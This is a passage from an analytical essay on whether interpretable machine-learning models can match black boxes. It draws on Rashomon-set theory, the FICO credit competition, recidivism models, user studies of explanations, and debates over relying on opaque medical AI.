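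The Rashomon ratio can also mislead, because it compares models with the best in their own class. A class that contains only two equally inaccurate models has a ratio of 100%. So a high ratio among shallow trees doesn't show that any of them matches a neural network. That conclusion depends on the analyst's finding that the simpler class does at least as well in tests, which has been observed on particular datasets but not proved in general.

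The proof in the last row has a similar gap. If the loss changes only slightly between neighbouring models, and the best complex model has a simple neighbour, that neighbour must be almost as good, however many other good models there are. Assuming that a simple neighbour exists therefore assumes most of the conclusion. The size of the set of good models still matters, because if they fill a wide region, even thinly scattered simple models are likely to fall inside it. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a simple class drawn at random from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 random draws are enough to include a good one with a probability of more than 99%. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 draws. They admit that nobody would choose simple models at random, and that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

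In the 2026 interview, Rudin says that she and her collaborators have results showing that, "under very general conditions", simple models do as well as complex ones on noisy data. Semenova and colleagues claim less in the 2023 paper, where they write that experiments, more than tight theoretical bounds, support the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets. When they added noise of up to 25% to 12 datasets and listed every good small tree each time, the number of good trees rose on average. They also proved that adding noise to the inputs always raises the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

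The theory suggests that an analyst should first run several standard methods. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. The theory also predicts where the search will fail. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that the set can be tiny when a complicated function determines the outcome without noise. A black box's own predictions are outcomes of this kind. A simple model may therefore predict loan defaults as well as a neural network does and still imitate that network poorly, which gives lenders a reason to fit simple models to the defaults rather than to the network's predictions.

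### Loans, courts, manholes and mammograms

The best-documented case is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO with Google and several universities. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would default, using 23 variables from each borrower's credit history. The organisers asked them to build a black box and then explain it, because they didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible. One team, which included Rudin, submitted an interpretable model anyway and won a prize from FICO. The model sorts the variables into groups, such as late payments, scores each group with a small model, and combines the scores in another small model.

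The table shows how that model and others performed. Boosted trees are a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Support vector machines find the straight or curved boundary that best separates the two groups. The sparse additive model uses 11 of the 23 variables, and a program found it in about three seconds.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
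| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Neural network, 8 layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model (the prize winner) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Sparse additive model | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Decision tree with 7 leaves | about 72% | not given |

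Results varied by about two percentage points from one test sample to another, so most of these differences could be chance. The two smallest models match the neural network and the boosted trees. The sparse additive model's AUC is 0.015 below the prize winner's, so it would correctly order about 15 fewer of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter.

FICO's data refute the organisers' assumption, but they are weak evidence about other problems. Plain logistic regression did as well as anything more elaborate, so the data apparently had little complicated structure that a black box could use. Rudin and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that the borrowers were unusually hard to tell apart, and that if simple models succeed on data chosen for a contest about black boxes, they should succeed in many other places.

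Older evidence comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company. In his reply to Breiman's 2001 paper, he wrote that every model he had fitted with 27 to 36 variables performed the same on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

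Rudin compares her three-rule list with COMPAS and reports similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions for defendants in Broward County, but she gives no percentages in the article. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a learning algorithm, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that the rule list matches the best black box. Two other studies she cites, from 2013 and 2017, are better evidence because they found little difference between simple models and standard machine-learning methods in predicting reoffending.

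The New York manhole project suggests that readable models can help people improve the data. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. But Rudin recalls in the AIhub interview that a black box's suggestions for repairs made no sense, and that after the engineers helped correct the simple models and the records, the predictions became much better than the black box's had been. This is a good reason to use readable models while developing a system. It is weaker evidence about the finished system, because the corrected records would presumably have helped a black box too.

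Mammograms are an intermediate case, since the input is an image but the outcome, a cancer that may appear years later, is uncertain. Mirai is a neural network that predicts this risk. *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report by the professional society INFORMS on a keynote Rudin gave to the society, describes how her team found that the network relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. Nobody had recognised this asymmetry as a warning sign. In 2024 the team published AsymMirai, a much simpler model built around it. The simpler model performed "nearly as well" and could show where in the breast the risk signal was.

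The word "nearly" implies that the readable model lost some accuracy, and in cancer screening even a small loss may matter. The case also complicates a remark in Rudin's 2019 article that if a black box can exploit a hidden pattern, a transparent model might also find it. Here a transparent model did eventually use the pattern, but the black box found it first.

### Where black boxes still predict better

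Lipton warned in 2016 against giving up predictive power too readily. He wanted people to check that their desire for transparency was justified and not just an institution's prejudice against new methods. He argued that transparent models might win doctors' trust now but hold back the longer-term aim of better health care. His warning applies only where transparency reduces predictive power, so it matters how simple models compare with the strongest alternatives.

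*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small tables, but that boosted trees generally beat neural networks. Simple models should therefore be tested against boosted trees, but Rudin's statement to the Senate compares them with deep learning, which is usually easier to match on this kind of data. Her FICO results do include boosted trees, and the simple models matched those too.

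*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. When the task was to predict a number, such as a price, the best performers were the explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves come from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. An analyst who tried only a weaker method could easily mistake its poor results for a limitation of interpretable models in general. Methods that optimise for few terms also took significantly longer to train.

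Additive models do worst when the effect of one variable depends on another. Designers can add terms for pairs of variables, as Caruana and colleagues did in their pneumonia model, or use boosted trees with at most two splits on any path. Each path then involves at most two variables, so the model equals a sum of terms for single variables and pairs. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) reports that such trees can predict better than explainable boosting machines. These models still qualify as interpretable by their form, because people can draw every term as a graph.

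Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models' graphs for pairs of variables are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against what experts know. He replaces each graph with a single smooth hump, which may be steeper on one side than the other. On six benchmarks, the simplified model was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with unrestricted pairs.

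Koike's result suggests that part of the trade-off exists among interpretable models themselves. A researcher may report that an additive model matches the accuracy of boosted trees, even though its surfaces are too jagged for a doctor to use and a version that a doctor could use is slightly less accurate. Lipton made the same point about linear models. To test for a trade-off fairly, researchers have to require that people can actually read the models, but most benchmarks record only which family a model belongs to.

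Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are a newer competitor. Developers train a large network on many tables, and it can then predict outcomes in a new table from example rows, without being retrained. Nobody can follow such a network's calculations, but it can help people build a readable model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which combinations of variables an additive model should include.

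Rudin and colleagues similarly recommend that analysts first measure how well black boxes do and then try to match that score with a modern interpretable method. A black box may also help in finding the interpretable model. One of their programs, for example, uses the cut-off points in boosted trees to narrow its search for a single good tree. Analysts can then see how much accuracy, if any, they would lose with an interpretable model before deciding whether to use it.

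Published comparisons probably exaggerate the differences between methods. Rudin notes that journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains or none, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. She and her colleagues also point out that methods score so similarly on ordinary datasets that other researchers had to assemble a collection of hard ones. But people who invent interpretable methods have the same incentive to neglect rivals.

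These results are reasonably consistent with Rudin's claim for noisy tabular datasets of moderate size, where the measured gap is often too small to distinguish from chance. They don't support the unqualified sentence in her Senate statement. The rule she proposed there, which would allow a black box only when no equally accurate interpretable model exists, also needs a definition of "equally". With enough test cases, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would be detectable, and a company could cite it to keep its black box. A regulator would have to choose a tolerance, much like the ε in the definition of the Rashomon set.

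Even a real loss of accuracy doesn't always meet Grote and Buchholz's other condition, that the choice between accuracy and interpretability be hard. Rudin herself doesn't object to a black box that outlines organs in a medical scan, because a person can look at the outline and correct it.

### Equally good models with different reasons

The existence of many good models helps Rudin find a simple one, but it also creates a problem, because the reasons for a prediction may be quite different in another model that is just as accurate as the one she picks. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes such models as fitting equally well but processing the information in the data in substantially different ways.

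Rudin and colleagues, for example, measured how much each FICO model relied on a variable by shuffling the variable's values among the borrowers and recording how much the model's loss grew. A score of 1.18 means the loss grew by 18%, and 1.00 means the shuffling made no difference.

| Model | Outside risk score | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
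| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Logistic regression and the two-layer additive model are both readable and nearly equal in accuracy. Logistic regression relies most on how much of their credit limit people have used, while the additive model relies very little on that variable. A borrower refused by logistic regression might learn that her card balances were too high, and one refused by the additive model might learn that she had applied for credit too often. Each explanation could accurately describe its own model without establishing what makes people default.

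The models can also disagree about who will default. Semenova and colleagues proved a limit on the average share of training cases for which two models in a Rashomon set make different predictions. If the best model has error L and the tolerance is ε, the share is at most

2(L + ε)(1 − L − ε) + 2ε

With a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 13% when the best model is wrong 5% of the time, and about 45% when it is wrong 30% of the time. Actual disagreement may be much lower. But the noise that allows a simple model to perform about as well as the best one also allows similarly accurate models to treat the same person differently. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this problem in predictions of reoffending, where a defendant's rating may depend on which of several equally accurate models the court happened to adopt. A different sample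 of training data can also change the rating.

How serious this is depends on what people want from the model. A defendant who asks why he was rated high-risk gets a true answer from a readable model, and he can check it. He may still object that another model that is just as accurate would have rated him low-risk. A scientist who wants to know which genes cause a disease is worse off, because a single readable model may predict well and still use the wrong genes.

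In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose measuring a variable's importance across an entire class of well-performing models instead of in a single model. They reject Breiman's suggestion of merging many good models into one, because there may be many equally good ways to merge them. In the AIhub interview, Rudin explains that an analyst can use their approach to learn which variables matter to every good model, which matter to none, and which matter only to some. A later method from her group repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data, so that the results don't depend on a few unusual records.

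Rudin also sees multiplicity as an opportunity. Critics call a method unstable if small changes in the data produce quite different trees, but she replies that experts can then choose the tree that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. Her group's program TreeFARMS lists all the good small trees for a dataset. For the COMPAS data, an interactive display lets people browse the 1,365 best trees and discard any that break a rule, such as a limit on unequal error rates. This gives real control over the model to experts, or to whoever else does the choosing. A lender could use the same display to find the model whose reasons sound most respectable.

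Studying the whole set has practical limits. Programs can list every good model only when the class of models is fairly small, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes a complete list as generally out of reach. A measured variable may also seem important only because it stands in for one that nobody recorded. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the method to such cases. The results also depend on the tolerance and on the class of models. An analyst who looked only at logistic regressions of the FICO data might conclude that every good model needs the share of credit in use, although the two-layer additive model predicts at least as well and barely uses it.

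## What experiments show about people's understanding

Under Lipton's strictest test, a model is transparent if a person could work through it. Rudin expects people to catch faults in models they can read. Both depend on what people can do, so researchers have to give people a model or an explanation and observe how they use it.

### Measures of understanding that can disagree

The most direct way to measure simulatability is to ask people to predict the model's output. Researchers can also check whether people notice the model's mistakes, whether they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong, and whether they feel they understand it. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people do the task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand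 and trust it.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose three doctors each decide whether to admit the same 100 patients, and a model gives them advice that is right for 80 of the patients.

| | Advice predicted correctly | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice overruled (of 20) | Correct final decisions | Felt understanding (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 98 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 6 |
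| Dr Brown | 60 | 76 | 12 | 88 | 3 |
| Dr Clark | 60 | 64 | 4 | 68 | 6 |

Dr Adams has learned the model's rule but can't tell when the rule fails, so she does exactly as well as the model alone. Dr Brown often can't guess what the model will advise, but she has some medical knowledge that the model lacks. Dr Clark feels as confident as Dr Adams and makes the worst decisions of the three. Dr Brown follows the advice 84 times and Dr Clark 80 times, so a study that recorded only how often doctors followed the model's advice would hardly distinguish them.

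### Apartment prices with visible and hidden models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people do better with simple models whose workings they can see. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

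The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether its weights were visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers chose the last two apartments so that the model would price them far too high. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which they invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced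 both because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were.

People who saw the two-variable model with its weights were the best at predicting its output. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the hidden eight-variable model, though they said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

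Seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment. Their estimates stayed closer to that prediction than those of people who couldn't see the weights. They also made larger errors on the two-bathroom apartment, whose true price was known. People with no model made the smallest errors there.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave nearly the same results. In both experiments, people who used the visible eight-variable model had the most trouble predicting its output, strayed furthest from its good predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it fits Lipton's warning that a linear model is not necessarily easy to follow.

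The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a finer measure of reliance:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-variable model and the hidden eight-variable one, or between hidden predictions labeled "Model" and those labeled "Human Expert". This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

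The difference may be that these participants had priced every apartment themselves before they heard about the model, so they had already looked at each apartment's layout. The last experiment tested this idea by showing half of its 800 participants a notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no notice, but the difference was not significant among those who saw one. The weights had apparently drawn people's attention away from the apartment.

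Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest another reason for the first two results. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed it would predict a lower price. That guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate and may have lowered it, in which case misunderstanding the model helped them.

These results count against the view that visible, simple models help their users. A model with two variables is about as simple as a useful model can be, and people learned to predict its output. Yet they made no better decisions with it, and in three of the four experiments, seeing the weights made them worse at catching a large mistake by the model, the task where Rudin expects readable models to help most.

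However, the experiments don't compare Rudin's remedy with the practice she opposes. The hidden model was an equally accurate linear model, and no post-hoc explanation came with it. Transparency also helped the researchers, who could design the trap apartments because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. By inspecting the model before use, they could predict errors that participants did not notice when using it one apartment at a time.

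### Data scientists with additive models and SHAP

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues compared an inherently interpretable model with a post-hoc explanation. Caruana, who led the pneumonia reanalysis, was a co-author. The researchers gave some data scientists an additive model with a graph for each variable, and others boosted trees with SHAP explanations. The two models were almost equally accurate.

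The models predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000 in 1994, using census data in which the researchers had planted faults. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Predicted income then jumped at exactly 38.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company worked through the exercise while the researchers watched. Only four questioned the jump at 38. One participant saw it on the additive model's graph and concluded that it "makes sense". Only one of the eleven noticed that three categories of worker were the same category under different names. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

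The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables seemed to matter most. People using the additive model read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP, felt more confident in their reading and found the task less demanding. When the names were rearranged, they also had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did.

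This is limited evidence for Rudin's preference. The two software packages draw different charts, so the advantage may come partly from better graphics. More importantly, the advantage did not carry over into decisions. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data or the model, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as fit to deploy. The groups did not differ significantly on either point, even when the charts were nonsense.

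A more recent comparison favours post-hoc explanation, but it had no human participants. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns a set of explanations into a predictor and measures how well that predictor predicts the real outcomes. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes had 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP explanations had 0.895. On this evidence, someone who explains a black box instead of using an additive model gains some accuracy and loses little of the information the additive model would have provided.

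That calculation measures what a perfect reader could extract from the explanations. The people Kaur and colleagues surveyed read SHAP charts less accurately than an additive model's graphs, so real users may extract less. Good prediction also doesn't show that the explanations describe how the black box actually reaches its outputs.

### Explanations that win undeserved trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, examined what happens when someone chooses an explanation to reassure people. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students were clearest that the model should leave out race and gender. The facts they wanted most were prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

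The researchers then built a model that went against the students' wishes by using race and gender and ignoring the two facts they wanted it to use. It was right about 83% of defendants in the test data. The researchers also fitted three surrogates that imitated the model closely but used different variables. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

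| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed only correlations. Rudin described this danger, that a surrogate with high fidelity can give the wrong reasons. This deception is also easier than the attacks on LIME and SHAP, because the company only has to pick a convenient surrogate and doesn't have to tamper with its model.

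Six other students used an interactive tool that let them ask how the model treated particular groups, such as defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they choose the questions.

Seeing the actual model helped the law students but had hindered the people pricing apartments, probably because the models had different kinds of faults. The students had already decided that using race was unacceptable, and the word appeared in the rules. In the apartment model, the weight on bathrooms was not obviously wrong until the model had to price an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

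The students' answers also show a weakness in judging a model by its variables. The surrogate that persuaded 88% of them makes the same decision as the rejected model for about 98% of defendants. If a court adopted that surrogate, it would have a readable model that does not use race but makes nearly all the same decisions as the one the students refused to trust.

### Clinicians and a biased model

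*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested professionals on a task close to their work. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw an AI model's predictions, some of which were systematically biased, and about half also saw explanations based on the patient's images.

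When the clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided performance. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not restore it. This is stronger evidence than the law students' answers, since the participants were trained clinicians and the researchers could count their mistakes. It counts against the hope that doctors will use an explanation to notice that a model is relying on the wrong thing and overrule it.

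The gain of 4.4 points combines the effect of the predictions with that of the explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study that separates these effects. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The second increase was not statistically significant, so the map may have added a little accuracy or none.

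Explanations can also make people defer too much to a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, including when it was wrong. The explanations made them more like Dr Adams, the one of the three doctors who never overrules the model.

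Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two controlled experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and the other on judging whether a text was positive or negative. For deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably made people more accurate. The two tasks differed greatly in how much explanations could add to what people could do alone. Presumably, most people can tell a positive text from a negative one without help, but few know the signs of a deceptive one. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

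### The "portable" X-rays

Rudin says an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed the fault reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

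The network could score well without finding any disease. Ranking the images only by which of the two institutions they came from gave an AUC of 0.861, and another network could identify the institution from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Images from within Mount Sinai contained similar clues. Its emergency department and its wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia. The emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text, including a mark for a portable scanner. Zech and colleagues write that they noticed these features only "after manual image review".

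An explanation method did reveal something similar in the NIH images. Zech's blog post about the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, shows heatmaps in which the word "PORTABLE" counts towards a diagnosis of pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Technicians take portable X-rays at the bedside when patients are too ill to move, so the word is a sign of illness, but it is not evidence about the lungs.

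Rudin is therefore partly right, since a heatmap can expose a cue that is a printed word. The heatmaps also highlighted the edges of the images, which were harder to interpret, and Zech could only suggest that the framing might identify the scanner. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. If most regions of an image can each identify the hospital, a heatmap can hardly narrow down the cue.

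Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find spurious cues they haven't been told to look for. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they tied one label to a planted cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that label more than 85% of the time.

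Saliency maps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the researchers chose images that contained them and asked about the right label. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag even when the network ignored it, so a bright patch on a printed word doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some people saw the results of a concept test, which measures how much the output depends on something the user names and gives examples of, such as stripes. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median scores.

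| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the flawed network only when they had both a warning and a concept test, and someone must already have thought of a cue to test for it. Without a warning, saliency maps and concept tests made people more doubtful of the flawed network than of the sound one, but influential images made them equally wary of both.

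*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc methods may be effective for detecting unknown cues. A suitable statistical comparison might well find traces of a cue in the explanations. But someone who has only one network, and no sound one to compare it with, would still have to recognise those traces.

Rudin's claim that the fault would "never have gone unnoticed" is therefore too strong for explained models. None of these studies tests it for an interpretable image classifier. A network like ProtoPNet might display the word "portable" as one of its prototypes, but it could also match images by contrast or framing without making that clear. The claim is more plausible for tabular data, where a "portable scanner" column would appear by name in a short list of rules.

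### What the experiments leave open about experts at work

Most of these participants were not experts doing their own jobs. The people pricing apartments were laypeople, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that specialists, or people using rule lists instead of linear models, might behave differently. The law students would not be held accountable for a bail decision. The clinicians in the Jabbour study worked from written cases and could not examine a patient or order another test.

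Experience could change the results in either direction. A radiologist who uses the same system for a year may learn where it fails, which the people in these short studies had little chance to do. She may also stop looking at its explanations once they become routine, especially when she is short of time.

The studies also provide more evidence about using a finished model than about building one. In the pneumonia and manhole projects, readable models helped during development, when people could question the data, consult specialists and change the model. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed came closest to that situation, but they worked with unfamiliar census records and had no specialist to consult.

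## Relying on a model without understanding it

People in these experiments seldom used a model better when they could see how it worked, which raises the question of whether they needed to understand it. Some philosophers think people may rely on a model that nobody understands if testing has shown it to be reliable. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this view reliabilism.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

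The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for reliabilism in 2019. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. They rely on these drugs because of evidence that patients improve, and London thinks they should judge models the same way, preferably by randomised trials. Krishnan's advice to directly pursue the aims behind interpretability also supports testing models, since testing is one way to pursue safety.

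Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. London thinks medical knowledge of causes is too limited to justify insisting on explanations. He calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for their extra mistakes.

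London reads the pneumonia case differently from Lipton. He argues that the network correctly predicted that patients with asthma seldom died, given the care they were getting, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home, a use nobody had tested. He would therefore have regulators approve each model only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. But the pneumonia researchers wanted a model for deciding hospital admissions, and a readable rule alerted them that the network was unsuitable. A trial would probably have exposed the problem too, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without the care they needed.

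### What a reliable model has to show

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to spell out what makes a model reliable. They argue that doctors are justified in believing a model's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, and they list four kinds of evidence for this:

- Developers have compared the model's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
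- They have checked that the results don't come from some quirk of the model, such as a poor simplification.
- Similar systems have a record of successes and failures that people can consult.
- Experts have judged the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that post-hoc explanations can't replace this evidence. If a second program produces a heatmap of a network's workings, users need a reason to trust that program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against explaining black boxes, but it doesn't apply to Rudin's remedy, because a list of three rules needs no second program to explain it. They also challenge her remedy directly, asking whether building interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. It would only where such models predict much worse.

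Grote objects that the four conditions are too vague to apply. He also finds the formal definition too weak, because it requires only that a reliable model be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. If the old model was right 55% of the time, a new one that is right 60% of the time might qualify as reliable. Lipton's advice about "interpretable" therefore applies to "reliable" too. The word means little unless its user specifies the task, the patients, the acceptable error rate and the alternative.

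A doctor still has to decide how to act on a reliable result. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and believe they were putting safety first.

### When conditions change

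The comparison with drugs is weakest when a model is used in a new place. If a drug trial included all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that its results hold elsewhere. Grote argues that they can't assume this about a model, which may fail at another hospital in the same city because staff there label data differently, use other cameras or treat different patients.

A model can become less useful where a disease is rarer, even if it responds to sick and healthy people exactly as before. Suppose it detects 90% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of people without pneumonia. About 82% of its alarms would be correct at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study showed signs of pneumonia, but only about 10% would be correct at the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% of the X-rays did.

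One of Grote's examples is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, the system could not grade many images because of poor lighting. In another, several networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays turned out to rely on text markers, the edges of the images and the position of patients' shoulders.

The two failures call for different remedies. A trial on site would have revealed the poor lighting that affected the eye-disease system, without anyone having to look inside the system. Knowing what the Covid-19 networks relied on gave a reason to expect them to fail at hospitals where nobody had tested them yet. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new conditions. London can reply that he already asks for tests on varied data and for continued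 checks after a hospital adopts a model. But someone who can read the model may foresee a failure that those continued checks would find only after it had begun.

### Adding facts the model lacks

Rudin objects that even an accurate black box is hard to combine with information from outside its database. For example, a judge may know that a crime was much worse than its charge suggests. Rudin thinks many judges may not realise that COMPAS leaves them to account for the seriousness of the crime.

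Suppose a model puts a defendant's risk of rearrest at 30%, and the judge learns that the defendant has just lost his job. Assume that, other things being equal, losing a job doubles the odds of rearrest, from 3:7 to 6:7. If the model didn't consider employment, the judge should raise the risk to about 46%. If the model already included the job loss, the risk should stay at 30%, and a judge who raised it would be counting the same fact twice. If the model is readable, the judge can check whether it included the job loss.

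The judge could answer this question from a list of the inputs, even for a black box, so the objection is strongest against secret models. The list would not show how much other inputs, such as unpaid rent, already reflect the lost job. A readable model shows how much weight it gives those inputs, but the judge would still need to know how closely they correlate with unemployment. People also might not make the adjustment well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people a model's weights could make them worse at correcting it when it had overlooked something.

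### Mistakes in the inputs

Complicated models also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. If each of *n* fields has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a form contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each field independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73% with 130 fields, but about 3% with the three facts in Rudin's rule list. She argues that such mistakes make a model less accurate in practice. They can also be unfair, since two people with identical histories may get different bail decisions by chance.

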